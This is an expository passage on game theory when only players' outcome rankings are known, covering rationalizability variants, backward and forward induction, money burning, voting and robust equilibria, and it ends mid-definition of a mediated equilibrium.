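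### Games between undecided players

De Magistris (2024) proposed incomplete-preference rationalizability in *Incomplete preferences or incomplete information?*. The method repeatedly deletes strategies in games where players have incomplete preferences. The players know which lotteries each player can compare and how she ranks them. A strategy survives a round if, under some belief about the others' surviving strategies, the player prefers no other strategy to it.

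Suppose we discover that a player can compare two lotteries that we thought she couldn't. De Magistris shows that this may remove strategies from the prediction but never adds any. If a strategy survives when we include the new comparison, there is a belief under which she prefers no other strategy to it. Leaving out the comparison can't make her prefer another strategy, so the original one also survives without it. An analyst who overlooks some of the players' preferences may therefore keep too many strategies but won't wrongly exclude any.

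An undecided player may also be unable to assign probabilities to the other player's choices. Her belief is then the set of columns she thinks possible, and she rejects a strategy only if another gives her a preferred outcome against every column in that set. For the same reason as before, new comparisons never add strategies. Adding columns to her set never makes her reject more, because the alternative must then be better against more columns. So in a finite game we can find the surviving strategies by repeatedly deleting any strategy that another pure strategy beats against every surviving column. This deletes nothing in the running example, so all six combinations remain.

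Players without probabilities may still have a way to decide. An optimist compares strategies by the best outcome each could lead to, given the columns she thinks possible, while a pessimist compares them by the worst. Both need only a ranking of outcomes. In the running example, a Row player who thinks L and R are both possible chooses T or M if she is an optimist and B if she is a pessimist.

If both players are optimists and know this about each other, Row never plays B, and (T,L) is the only prediction. An optimist always chooses a strategy that is best against some single column. She picks a strategy that can reach the best outcome available in the columns she thinks possible, so no other strategy can do better in the column where that outcome occurs. Repeated deletion therefore leaves the point-rationalizable strategies, as it does for Weinstein's extremely risk-loving players.

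One might expect pessimists to behave like extremely risk-averse players, but they don't. In the following game, 5 is the best rank.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | 2 | 4 |
| **a** | 5 | 3 |
| **b** | 1 | 5 |

A pessimist chooses b if she is sure of R. Otherwise she chooses a, which is best against L and has the best worst outcome when both columns are possible. She never chooses s, although s is not Börgers-dominated, because a is worse than s against R and b is worse than s against L. A pessimist ignores how likely L is, but a very risk-averse expected-utility maximiser may choose s if she thinks L is unlikely, because the poor outcome there then counts for less.

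When there are ties, a pessimist may also choose a strategy that no expected-utility maximiser would. If s always gives her the middle outcome and two other strategies sometimes give her the best outcome and never the worst, she may still choose s, because all three have the middle outcome as their worst case.

### Players with hidden utility functions

Now suppose each player has a utility function, and the others know only that it belongs to a certain set. We assume private values, so what the others know doesn't affect how much she values an outcome.

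Belief-free rationalizability, which Pierpaolo Battigalli first proposed in 2003, identifies the strategies a player might choose for each utility function the player might have. *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) defines it for a wider class of games. With private values, we start with every pair of a strategy and a utility function, then remove pairs in rounds. A pair survives a round if the strategy is a best reply, for a player with that utility function, to some belief about the other players' surviving pairs. The concept is called belief-free because a player may think any of the others' possible utility functions likely or unlikely.

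In the running example, if x is 1/3 and only Row knows it, this gives the prediction we found earlier. Row may play T or M but not B, and Column may play L or R.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris introduced a more demanding concept, interim correlated rationalizability. It takes as given each player's beliefs about the others' utility functions, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable only if it is a best reply to a belief consistent with all of these. "Correlated" means that the player may believe the others' choices are related in any way to their utility functions or to each other.

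Suppose Column thinks there is a 40% chance that x is at least 1/2, and everyone knows this. Row plays B only if x is at least 1/2, so Column can't give B a probability above 40%. He therefore plays L, and Row replies with T whatever her x is.

De Magistris proves two results that connect these concepts under private values:

- A strategy is incomplete-preference rationalizable exactly when it is belief-free rationalizable for at least one utility function in the player's set. Because of the problem with s above, this requires undecided players to treat mixtures as options.
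- A strategy is belief-free rationalizable for a given utility function exactly when it is interim correlated rationalizable for a player who has that utility function and some possible set of beliefs about the others.

In a two-player game with mixtures available, any strategy that survives for an undecided player also survives for a player with a hidden utility function. Take the belief that justifies the strategy for the undecided player. Because mixtures are available, some utility function makes the strategy best given that belief. Each opposing strategy that she considers possible is also best for some utility function the opponent might have. Pairing each opposing strategy with such a function gives the belief about strategies and utility functions that belief-free rationalizability requires.

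The first result takes all the utility functions in a player's set together. If we learn which one she has, as when we learn that x is 1/3, we can exclude more of her strategies by using belief-free rationalizability, which allows for every belief she might have about the other players. If we also know those beliefs, we may be able to exclude still more, as in the example where Column thinks x is probably below 1/2.

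De Magistris also gives a game that shows how much can depend on whether the players know each other's utility functions. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column. Ann gets 2 if she plays U against L, M against C or D against R. She gets 0 if she plays U against R or D against L, and 1 otherwise. Bob's utilities, shown below, depend on a number λ between 0 and 1.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2.5λ | 2 − λ | 1 − λ |
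| **M** | 2λ | 3 − 2λ | 4 − 4λ |
| **D** | λ | 1 + λ | 3 − 3λ |

Suppose Ann knows λ. If λ is below 4/7, Bob does better with C than with L whatever Ann does, so he never plays L. If λ is above 1/2, he does better with C than with R whatever Ann does, so he never plays R, and Ann then does better with M than with D. At least one of these cases always applies, so (D,L) is impossible for every λ.

If only Bob knows λ, all nine combinations are possible. Ann may play D because she thinks λ is low and expects Bob to play R. But λ may be high, and Bob may play L because he expects Ann to play U. An analyst who solved the game separately for each λ and combined the predictions would wrongly exclude (D,L).

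This problem did not arise when we knew only the players' outcome rankings, because a single very risk-averse utility function then justified all of a player's surviving strategies. Here no single λ justifies both L and R. Bob's possible utility functions also rank the outcomes differently. For example, he prefers (U,L) to (U,C) if λ is 1 but not if λ is 0.

Incomplete preferences cannot describe everything that players might know about each other, even with private values. Suppose everyone knows that a voter either prefers a high tax to a medium one and a medium one to a low one, or has the opposite ranking. The two rankings disagree on every pair of taxes, so the corresponding incomplete preference doesn't rank any pair. It therefore allows that she likes the medium tax best, although everyone knows that she doesn't.

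### When an outcome's value depends on what others do

Without private values, we may not be able to infer a player's utilities in a game even if we know exactly how she chooses between lotteries. Morris and Takahashi (2012), in *Games in Preference Form and Preference Rationalizability*, illustrate this with Ann and Bob, who are deciding where to eat. They go to a new restaurant if both say yes to it and to their usual one if both say no. If they disagree, they go to the new restaurant with probability 2/3 and the usual one with probability 1/3. Both assign utility 15 to the new restaurant, 12 to the usual one and 0 to staying at home.

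Saying yes seems to be Ann's dominant strategy, because she gets 15 instead of 14 if Bob says yes, and 14 instead of 12 if he says no.

But the 15 may be an average. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob is equally likely to say yes or no, and that the new restaurant would be worth 30 to her if he says yes and 0 if he says no, perhaps because he knows something about it. Its average value is still 15, so she makes the same choices between lotteries as before. But saying yes now has an expected utility of 17, and saying no has 18.

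If Bob says yes, Ann loses 6 by saying no, because she gives up a 1/3 chance of a restaurant worth 18 more than the old one. If he says no, she gains 8 by also saying no, because she avoids a 2/3 chance of a restaurant worth 12 less. Saying yes is dominant only if the new restaurant is worth more than 12 to her whatever Bob says. An analyst who uses average utilities as the game's payoffs assumes, perhaps without noticing, that it is worth 15 in both cases.

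We saw earlier that letting a player's utility for an outcome vary with the column doesn't justify any additional strategies if she still ranks the outcomes in the known order. Ann's ranking does change, since she prefers the old restaurant if Bob says no. If the new restaurant were always at least as good as the old one, and better on average, she would have to say yes.

Morris and Takahashi's solution concept for such games is preference rationalizability. In the simplest case, where everyone knows how each player ranks lotteries, a strategy survives a round of elimination if it is a best reply under some belief about the others' surviving strategies and some assignment of utilities. The utilities may vary with what the others do, but they must stay within known limits, and their averages must match the player's choices between lotteries. In the restaurant example, the new restaurant must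 be worth between 0 and 120.

Another of their examples, an auction with a fixed price, shows more clearly how much these limits matter. Each of two bidders can bid high or low. A bidder wins if she alone bids high, and if both bid high, they toss a coin. Winning is worth 1 on average to each bidder, net of the price, and not winning is worth 0. With private values, both should bid high.

Now suppose the value of winning may depend on the other bidder's information, and could be anything between −v and v. If v is 3, a bidder may think there is a 2/3 chance that her rival bids high and winning is worth 3, and a 1/3 chance that he bids low and winning is worth −3. The average value of winning is still 1. But she wins only half the time against a high bid, so the expected utility of bidding high is (2/3 × 1/2 × 3) − (1/3 × 3) = 0, the same as from bidding low. She is more likely to win when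 the object is bad, which is called the winner's curse. Low bids are preference rationalizable if v is at least 3. If v is smaller, we can still predict that both will bid high.

Bergemann and Morris study games in which the players are also uncertain about something that affects them all. Suppose two people can each invest $1 in a project that pays each of them $4 if both invest and conditions are good, and nothing otherwise. If they care only about expected profit, investing is worthwhile when there is at least a 25% chance that conditions are good and the other invests. If both think there is a 10% chance of good conditions, and this is common knowledge, investing is not interim correlated rationalizable. But it is belief-free rationalizable, because that concept ignores how likely the players think good conditions are, as long as they consider them possible.

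The more permissive prediction is appropriate if the players may know more than we think. Bergemann and Morris show that belief-free rationalizability describes what could happen in equilibrium if players may receive additional information, such as news that makes one of them much more confident about the project.

### Unknown payoffs and sharp predictions

Players' choices can be predicted precisely even if the players know little about each other's payoffs. In another of Bergemann and Morris's examples, each player has a private number between 0 and 1 and chooses a number in the same range. Her best choice is her private number plus γ times the total amount by which she expects the others' choices to exceed their own private numbers.

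Suppose there are three players and γ is 0.4. If two of them each choose within a distance d of their private numbers, their differences add up to at most 2d, so the third player should choose within 0.8d of hers. The possible difference shrinks by a fifth with each round of this reasoning, so the only choice left for each player is her private number. If γ is 0.6, the possible difference grows, and we cannot exclude any choice. With n players, the prediction is unique if the absolute value of γ is less than 1/(n − 1).

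van Sloun (2025), in *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, analyses price competition between two firms that don't know each other's costs. Each firm sells a − p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Let a be 10, and suppose that each firm's cost per unit is between $0 and $4 and that prices can't exceed $40. A firm that maximises expected profit should charge half the sum of 10, its own cost and the price it expects from its rival.

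Each firm believes that its rival's cost is distributed uniformly over the lower half of the range, uniformly over the upper half, or as some mixture of the two. It therefore places the rival's expected cost between $1 and $3. A firm whose own cost is $2 can then rule out more prices in each round.

| Round | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $26.00 |
| 2 | $8.75 | $19.25 |
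| 3 | $10.13 | $15.88 |
| Limit | $11.50 | $12.50 |

In the first round, the rival might charge anything from $0 to $40, so the firm should charge between $6 and $26. The same reasoning shows that a rival with cost c should charge between $5 + c/2 and $25 + c/2. The lowest price the firm can expect from the rival is therefore $5.50, if it expects the rival's cost to be $1, and the highest is $26.50, if it expects a cost of $3. These two expectations determine the prices in the second round.

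The range shrinks because a firm raises its price by only 50 cents for every dollar that it expects its rival to add. More than one price remains possible because the firms' beliefs about costs can still differ. If everyone knew that both firms expected a cost of $2, we would predict exactly $12 for this firm. If the firms could hold any belief about each other's costs, we would predict a price between $11 and $13.

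To simplify the analysis, van Sloun assumes that a firm is certain what its rival would charge at each possible cost. Dropping this assumption would not change the predictions here, because the firm's best price depends only on the average price it expects its rival to charge.

We have assumed that the firms maximise expected profit, but the range from $11 to $13 doesn't depend on their attitudes to risk. When any belief about costs is allowed, the rival's price could be anywhere from $10 to $14. The firm's best price is $11 if the rival charges $10, and $13 if the rival charges $14. Whatever the rival charges, the firm's profit falls as it moves further from its best price, so $11 is always better than any lower price, and $13 than any higher one.

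The narrower range, from $11.50 to $12.50, does depend on the firms' attitudes to risk. A very risk-averse firm might charge less than $11.50, because it would give more weight to the possibility that its rival charges a low price.

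## Games played over time

In most of the games so far, the players choose at the same time, so each has to compare lotteries over what the others might do. If they instead take turns and see every earlier move, their outcome rankings alone often determine how they will play.

In the running example, the rankings leave all six combinations possible when Row and Column choose simultaneously. If Row moves first and Column sees her choice, he will answer T or M with L, and B with R. T then gives Row her best outcome, B her middle one and M her worst, so she plays T and the result is (T,L), whatever the value of x. If Column moves first, Row will answer L with T and R with M. Column gets 1 from playing L and 0 from playing R, so he plays L, and the result is again (T,L).

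### Working backwards

This method, called backward induction, starts with the last decisions, where every move leads to a sure outcome. We work out which move the player would choose at each one. The player who moves just before that then also knows which outcome each of her moves leads to, and we continue back to the first move. Nobody has to compare lotteries, so attitudes to risk don't affect the prediction.

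In an example by Bonanno, Amy and Beth are dissolving a business partnership with assets of $100,000. Amy offers either an even split or a 70–30 split in her own favour, and Beth accepts or goes to court. The court would award Amy 60% and Beth 40%, and each would pay $20,000 in legal fees.

| Amy's offer | If Beth accepts | If Beth rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Even split** | Amy $50,000, Beth $50,000 | Amy $40,000, Beth $20,000 |
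| **70–30 split** | Amy $70,000, Beth $30,000 | Amy $40,000, Beth $20,000 |

If both care only about their own money, Beth will accept either offer, so Amy proposes the 70–30 split. But Beth may feel that only an even split is fair, and prefer to lose $10,000 rather than accept less. She would then reject the 70–30 split, leaving Amy with $40,000 instead of the $50,000 she would get from an even split, so Amy offers the even split. To predict this, we need to know how Beth ranks the outcomes, but not how strongly she feels about fairness.

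Backward induction can give several answers if a player is indifferent between two moves. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, describe the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a whole-number percentage of some good and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about her own share is therefore indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for 100%. The first player demands 100% if she would accept it and 99% if she would not.

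The method can also work when some comparisons are missing from a player's ranking. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) shows that if the known preferences contain no cycles, we can extend them to a complete ranking and then work backwards from the end of the game. Different extensions may give different predictions.

### Rationality at every move

If players see only some of the earlier moves, the player who makes the last decision may not know what outcome each choice will lead to, so we again need to consider her beliefs. A strategy in such a game is a plan for every point where the player might have to move, except those that her own earlier moves rule out.

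Guarino calls a strategy sequentially rational if some consistent utility function and system of beliefs make it the best plan at every point it can reach. The system gives the player a belief at each point. She updates it by the usual rules of probability as she learns what the others have done. If something happens that she had given probability zero, she forms a new belief that allows for it. Her utility function stays the same throughout.

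We test for sequential rationality by applying Börgers dominance at each point in the game. A strategy is conditionally Börgers-dominated if, at some point it can reach, it is Börgers-dominated in the smaller game that contains only the strategies that can lead there. Guarino proves that a strategy is sequentially rational exactly when it is not conditionally Börgers-dominated.

The harder part is to find one utility function and one system of beliefs that work at every point. With two players, we can again use the very risk-averse utility function from the proof of Börgers's theorem. Suppose a strategy s is not conditionally Börgers-dominated. Then, at the player's first move, there is a set Q of opposing strategies on which nothing weakly dominates s, and the belief from that proof makes s the best choice.

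At a later point, the player drops the strategies in Q that could not have led there. No strategy weakly dominates s on those that remain. If one did, she could have planned from the start to follow s but switch to that strategy if she reached this point, and that plan would weakly dominate s on all of Q. So s is still best under her updated belief. If no strategy in Q could have led to this point, she is surprised, and we construct a new belief in the same way from a set of strategies that could have led to it.

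### What a move reveals

In one of Guarino's examples, Ann can enter or take an outside option, which ends the game with outcome z1. If she enters, she chooses T or D while Bob chooses L or R. Bob knows that she has entered but doesn't see whether she picks T or D.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | z2 | z3 |
| **D** | z4 | z5 |

Ann ranks z2 first, then z1, then z5, with z3 and z4 tied for last. Entering and playing D gives her z4 or z5, and she prefers z1 to both, so she won't do this, whatever she believes about Bob. If Bob sees her enter and believes she is rational, he can infer that she will play T. Inferring a player's future moves from her past ones in this way is called forward induction.

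Suppose Bob ranks z5 first, then z1, then z2, with z3 and z4 tied for last. He would like Ann to play D so that he could reply with R, but he expects T, so he plays L, which gives him z2 instead of z3. Ann can foresee this, so she enters, plays T and gets her favourite outcome.

Without the outside option, we couldn't rule out any choice, because T is Ann's best choice against L and D is her best against R, while Bob does best with L against T and with R against D. Bob can infer how Ann will play from her decision not to take the outside option.

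Bob also has to know, when he chooses, that she has entered. If he had to commit to L or R in advance, he might be certain that she would take the outside option, and L and R would then be equally good for him. We could still rule out her entering and playing D, but nothing else.

An outside option can also let us predict play in the running example without knowing x. Suppose Row can decline to play and receive something she ranks above her middle outcome but below her best. Entering and playing B is then worse for her than declining, so if she enters, Column expects T or M. He therefore plays L, and Row enters and plays T.

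With simultaneous moves, the order in which we delete Börgers-dominated strategies doesn't matter, but here it can. In another of Guarino's games, Ann ranks her outside option 4, where 5 is the best. If she enters, the players rank the outcomes as follows, with Ann's rank first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 5, 1 |

Entering and playing T gives Ann at most rank 3, so we can delete it. Bob then expects D if she enters, and plans to play C. If we instead start by deleting R, Bob's worst choice against both T and D, then D is worse than T for Ann once she has entered. We can then delete D, and Bob plans to play L. Ann takes the outside option in both cases, so only Bob's plan depends on the order of deletion. Guarino's procedure deletes every conditionally Börgers-dominated strategy in each round, which leaves Bob with C.

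Guarino also shows that there is a consistent utility function for each player under which forward induction with known utilities leaves the same strategies in every round. With simultaneous moves, we could also show that Börgers deletion never removes a strategy that is rationalizable for some other pair of consistent utility functions, but that argument doesn't carry over directly here. Players who know each other's utilities may delete every strategy that leads to a certain point in the game, and then they have no further guidance about what to expect there. They may therefore keep a plan for that point that someone who knew only the rankings would delete.

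### When forward and backward induction agree

Suppose players see all earlier moves and the game has no relevant ties, meaning that a player is never indifferent between two endings when her choice determines which of them the game can reach. Guarino proves that repeatedly deleting conditionally Börgers-dominated strategies then leaves only the backward-induction outcome. Pierpaolo Battigalli proved a similar result in 1997 for players who know each other's utility functions.

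To see why ranks are enough, suppose t weakly dominates s. Then both strategies can reach some point where they prescribe different moves. From there the strategies lead to different ends, and the player is not indifferent between any two of them. So t is strictly better than s against every opposing strategy that leads to this point, which makes s conditionally Börgers-dominated.

In these games, the procedure therefore deletes the same strategies as repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels proved in 1997 that the order of deletion doesn't affect the outcome if, whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others do, all the other players are too. Games without relevant ties meet this condition, and one order of deletion reproduces backward induction.

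The two methods may still differ on what would happen after an unexpected move. Guarino illustrates this with a game by Philip Reny, in which Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The numbers are ranks, with Ann's first.

| Turn | Player | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 3, 0 | Turn 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 2 | Turn 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 2, 1 | Turn 4 |
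| 4 | Bob | 0, 3 | 4, 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at turn 4, so Ann would stop at turn 3, Bob would stop at turn 2, and Ann stops at turn 1.

Forward induction also predicts that Ann will stop at once, but it gives Bob a different plan. If Ann continued, she would give up a sure 3. Stopping at turn 3 would earn her only 2, so Bob would conclude that she was hoping for 4 and meant to continue again. He would therefore continue at turn 2 and stop at turn 4.

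### Voting and burning money

Rankings are a natural starting point for predicting votes, since we often know which option a voter prefers but not by how much. Suppose three voters have to choose between a park, a library and a pool.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | Park | Library | Pool |
| **Voter 2** | Library | Pool | Park |
| **Voter 3** | Pool | Park | Library |

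The voters first choose between the park and the library, and then between the winner and the pool. In the second vote, the pool would beat the park but lose to the library. The first vote is therefore in effect between the pool and the library. Voters 1 and 2 prefer the library, so it wins. If voter 1 had supported the park in the first vote because she likes it best, the pool, her last choice, would have won.

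Guarino considers votes of this kind in which an odd number of people vote one after another, each seeing the earlier votes, and nobody is indifferent between two alternatives. When different patterns of votes elect the same alternative, everyone is indifferent between those patterns, as Marx and Swinkels's condition requires. Guarino concludes that repeated deletion selects the backward-induction outcome here too.

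Another application is to games in which a player can publicly destroy some of her own money. Here is a retelling of an example from *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle* (Battigalli, 1996). Ann and Bob each choose between a concert and a football match. Going to the concert together is worth $30 to Ann and $10 to Bob. Going to the match together is worth $10 to Ann and $30 to Bob. If they go to different events, they get nothing. Before they choose, Ann can burn $15 in front of Bob.

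1. If Ann burned the money and went to the match, she would lose at least $5. She can avoid any loss by not burning it, so we exclude this plan.
2. If Bob sees her burn the money, he therefore expects her to go to the concert, and he goes too.
3. So Ann can be sure of $15 by burning the money and going to the concert. Keeping the money and going to the match would give her at most $10, so we exclude this as well.
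4. If Bob sees her keep the money, he therefore also expects her to go to the concert, and he goes too.
5. Ann keeps the money, goes to the concert and gets $30.

So Ann gets her favourite outcome because she could have burned the money, even though she doesn't. We need to know how she ranks the outcomes, including those in which she burns money, but not her attitude to risk.

Guarino proves a general version for games in which Ann has a single favourite outcome and Bob's action in that outcome is his only best reply to hers. If she can burn any number of small enough sums, repeated deletion leaves only her favourite outcome, and she burns nothing.

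### After an unexpected move

Battigalli points out a puzzle in the money-burning argument. By the end of the argument, it is irrational for Ann to burn the money, since she can get $30 without doing so. Both of her plans that begin with burning money are therefore irrational, so if Bob nevertheless saw her burn it, it is unclear why he should expect her to go to the concert.

A similar objection applies to backward induction. In the following game, higher numbers are again better and Ann's come first.

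| Turn | Player | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 | Turn 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 | Turn 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |

By backward induction, Ann would stop at turn 3, so Bob would stop at turn 2, so Ann stops at turn 1. If she continues instead, Bob has seen her do something he thought a rational player wouldn't do, so he may doubt that she will stop at turn 3. If he thinks she will continue again, he should continue too, since he would get 4 instead of 2. If Ann expects him to continue, it is rational for her to continue at turn 1 and stop at turn 3, which earns her 3 instead of 1. So the prediction that Ann stops at turn 1 can fail even if both players are rational and each initially believes that the other is.

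*Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* informally describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that equates backward induction with common knowledge of rationality. But a player can't still know that another is rational after seeing the other make an irrational move, so we still have to decide what Bob would think after such a move.

Battigalli's answer is the best rationalization principle, under which players always believe that their opponents are following the most rational strategies consistent with what they have seen. The principle treats rationality as a matter of degree. Burning the money and going to the concert is a best reply if Ann believes that Bob will go to the concert only if she burns the money, whereas burning it and going to the match is not a best reply to any belief. So if Bob sees her burn it, he should expect her at the concert.

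The principle also restores the prediction in the three-turn game. Ann can't rationally continue at turn 3, but she could rationally continue at turn 1 if she expected Bob to continue and planned to stop at turn 3. Bob should therefore expect her to stop at turn 3, so he stops at turn 2.

Guarino's procedure relies on a similar assumption, that players keep believing in each other's rationality as long as the observed moves allow it. If they are also cautious, meaning they give some probability to every opposing strategy that could have led to the current point, they reject any strategy that another weakly dominates there. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) studies a cautious form of forward induction.

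Bob could also treat an unexpected move as a slip that tells him nothing about Ann's later choices. Bonanno mentions possible mistakes like this as one reason for a plan to cover points the player doesn't intend to reach. In the three-turn game, Bob would then still expect Ann to stop at turn 3, so backward induction still works. But forward induction would fail in the game with the outside option, because Bob couldn't infer that Ann will play T when she might have entered by mistake.

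Expected-utility theory doesn't settle which interpretation is right, since it doesn't determine what to believe after an event that had probability zero. In Reny's game, the interpretation doesn't change the predicted outcome, because Ann stops at once either way. But an analyst who wants to know how Bob would react if she continued has to choose one, because Bob would stop if he thought her move was a slip and continue if he thought it was deliberate.

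### Hidden moves and chance

Rankings become less informative again if players can't see the moves that matter to them. Guarino gives a game that amounts to the running example with x = 1/3, except that Row can first take an outside option that gives her the worst outcome. She should decline it and play the game, because B guarantees her something better. But Column learns nothing from this about whether she will play T, M or B, so we can predict no more about their choices than without the option.

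Players may also be unsure how others rank the outcomes. Bonanno discusses a story by Reinhard Selten about a chain store with a monopoly in two towns. In each town in turn, a businesswoman decides whether to open a competing shop. If she stays out, she earns $1 million elsewhere and the chain earns $5 million in that town. If she enters, the chain can either share the market, which earns each of them $2 million, or start a price war, which earns them both nothing.

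The chain might threaten a price war in the first town to scare off the second businesswoman. If this worked, the chain would earn $5 million in total, compared with $4 million from sharing both markets. But once the second businesswoman has entered, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market with her whatever happened in the first town. She therefore enters, and a price war in the first town would leave the chain with only $2 million in total. By backward induction, both women enter and the chain shares both markets.

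Bonanno notes that the threat can work only if some players are uncertain about something. Suppose the second businesswoman thinks the chain's owner may enjoy price wars. Entering is then a gamble between $2 million and nothing, while staying out earns her $1 million for certain. Like the student choosing between a safe and a risky project, she can't decide from her ranking of the outcomes alone. A price war in the first town might convince her that another is likely enough for her to stay out.

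Chance has a similar effect. Bonanno assumes that Amy and Beth know what the court would decide. Suppose instead that Beth is equally likely to be awarded 70% or 10% of the assets, which would leave her with $50,000 or a loss of $10,000 after legal fees. If she cares only about her own money, she will still accept an even split, because she can't do better in court and might do worse. But if Amy offers her $30,000, her answer depends on her attitude to risk.

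Amy's choice then becomes uncertain too. The even split gives her $50,000 for certain. Offering the 70–30 split gives her $70,000 if Beth accepts, and an even chance of $70,000 or $10,000 if Beth goes to court. To predict Amy's offer, we need to know her attitude to risk and what she believes about Beth's.

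## Equilibria that hold for every consistent utility function

When we know only how the players rank the outcomes, repeated deletion often leaves many strategies. Nash equilibrium usually gives a sharper prediction, because it also requires the players to expect correctly what the others will do. But a combination of strategies may be an equilibrium for one utility function and not for another, so we can rely on an equilibrium only if it holds for every utility function consistent with the rankings.

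### Pure and mixed equilibria

In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player randomises. We check for one by comparing each player's outcome with those she could get by changing only her own strategy. If every combination of strategies leads to a sure outcome, we only need to know how each player ranks the outcomes. In the running example, (T,L) is the only pure equilibrium. Row gets one of her best outcomes, and Column would do worse by switching to R. Neither fact depends on x, the utility of Row's safe option B.

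Pure equilibria are fairly common. Suppose two players have n strategies each and independently rank the outcomes in a random order without ties. In any combination of strategies, each player's strategy has a 1/n chance of being the best reply to the other's, so the combination is an equilibrium with probability 1/n². There are n² combinations, so the average number of pure equilibria is one, however large the game. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, however, usually removes nothing from large random games.

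Some games have no pure equilibrium. If the players of a finite game take turns switching to a best reply, they either reach a pure equilibrium or cycle. *Ordinal Games* examines games without such cycles. It also shows that, under some technical conditions, pure equilibria exist in a class of games similar to those with strategic complementarities.

In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises. She must be indifferent between the strategies she randomises over, and whether she is indifferent usually depends on her exact utilities. When x is above 1/2, the running example has an equilibrium in which Row plays T and B with probability 1/2 each and Column plays L with probability x. T and B then both earn x, while M earns only 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, M earns more than T and B, so there is no such equilibrium.

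The problem is worse in games that have only mixed equilibria. Conitzer gives a version of matching pennies in which Row wins at (U,L) and (D,R), Column wins at the other two, and each player prefers one way of winning to the other. The numbers show how each player ranks the outcomes, with 4 the best, and Row's rank is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **D** | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

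Whatever the combination, one player wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium. Let Row's utilities be 1, a, b and 0, from best to worst, and suppose Column plays L with probability q. Row is indifferent between U and D if

q + b(1 − q) = a(1 − q), or q = (a − b) / (1 + a − b).

No single q works for every consistent utility function. For example, q has to be 1/4 when a is 2/3 and b is 1/3, but 4/9 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Other consistent utility functions require other values between 0 and 1/2.

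A player is indifferent between two lotteries under every consistent utility function only if each rank has the same probability in both. In ordinary matching pennies, where each player cares only about winning, this happens when the opponent plays each strategy half the time. It can also happen with three ranks, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent chooses each move with probability 1/3, every reply gives equal chances of a win, a draw and a loss, so the usual equilibrium holds whatever a draw is worth.

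Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, use the term "ordinal Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium that holds for every consistent utility function, and argue that such equilibria rarely exist. (The "ordinal-Nash" of *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) is a different and much more permissive concept.) Pieroth and Bichler have in mind applications such as school admissions, where lotteries break ties between students, so even pure strategies have uncertain results. Their view seems too pessimistic for games in which every combination of pure strategies leads to a sure outcome, since pure equilibria are common there.

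Letting the players coordinate their randomising doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, someone draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution, and no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, finds that if we know only how each player ranks her own actions against each choice by the others, the only distributions certain to be equilibria are those that put all their probability on pure Nash equilibria.

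Barakat proves this for games with a continuous range of actions, but the same reasoning applies to finite games. Suppose that, under the distribution, Row sometimes doesn't play her best reply to R when Column plays R. If we multiply all her utilities against R by a large enough number, her ranking of her strategies against R stays the same, but always playing her best reply to R now gains more than it can lose against Column's other strategies. A full ranking of outcomes limits how much we can scale these utilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a full ranking includes the fact that beating rock is worth as much as beating scissors, so the usual equilibrium is still an equilibrium.

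### Replacing expected utility with a vote

In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define a mixed equilibrium that needs no utilities. They treat each strategy the opponent might play as a voter. The voter's weight is the probability that the opponent plays that strategy, and its ballot is the player's ranking of her own strategies against that strategy. A best reply is a strategy that wins the vote, or any mixture of the winners. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the voting rule meets a continuity condition.

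The prediction depends on the voting rule. In the running example, the voter for L ranks Row's strategies T, B, M, and the voter for R ranks them M, B, T. Suppose each ballot gives 1 point to the first choice, w to the second and 0 to the third. If L has weight q, T scores q, M scores 1 − q and B scores w. These scores equal Row's expected utilities when x = w, so an analyst who chooses w in effect chooses x. Counting only first choices sets both to 0, and the Borda count, which spaces the points evenly, sets both to 1/2.

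The vote also leaves out comparisons between outcomes in different columns. In Conitzer's matching-pennies game, the Borda count leads both players to use each strategy half the time. But if Column does this, U gives Row an even chance of ranks 4 and 2, while D gives her an even chance of ranks 3 and 1. U stochastically dominates D, so no expected-utility maximiser with this ranking would randomise between them. Gemp and colleagues deliberately omit such comparisons because a player may find it unnatural to compare outcomes across different choices by the others. But if we know the full ranking, their equilibrium may not be an equilibrium for any utility function consistent with it.

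### Deterring deviations with punishment

Conitzer keeps expected utility and changes the setting, so that a player who deviates from the agreed play faces punishment. In one version there is a mediator, a disinterested party that can act for the players. Each player first decides whether to hand over her choice to the mediator, which then follows a plan that everyone knows:

- If everyone hands over control, the mediator draws a combination of strategies from a distribution p. We call this the on-path play.
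- If only player i keeps control, the mediator draws the other players' strategies from a distribution q₋ᵢ, which serves as player i's punishment.

The plan is a robust mediated equilibrium if no player can gain by keeping control, whatever her utility function. For every player i, every consistent utility function u and every strategy a′ that player i might use instead,

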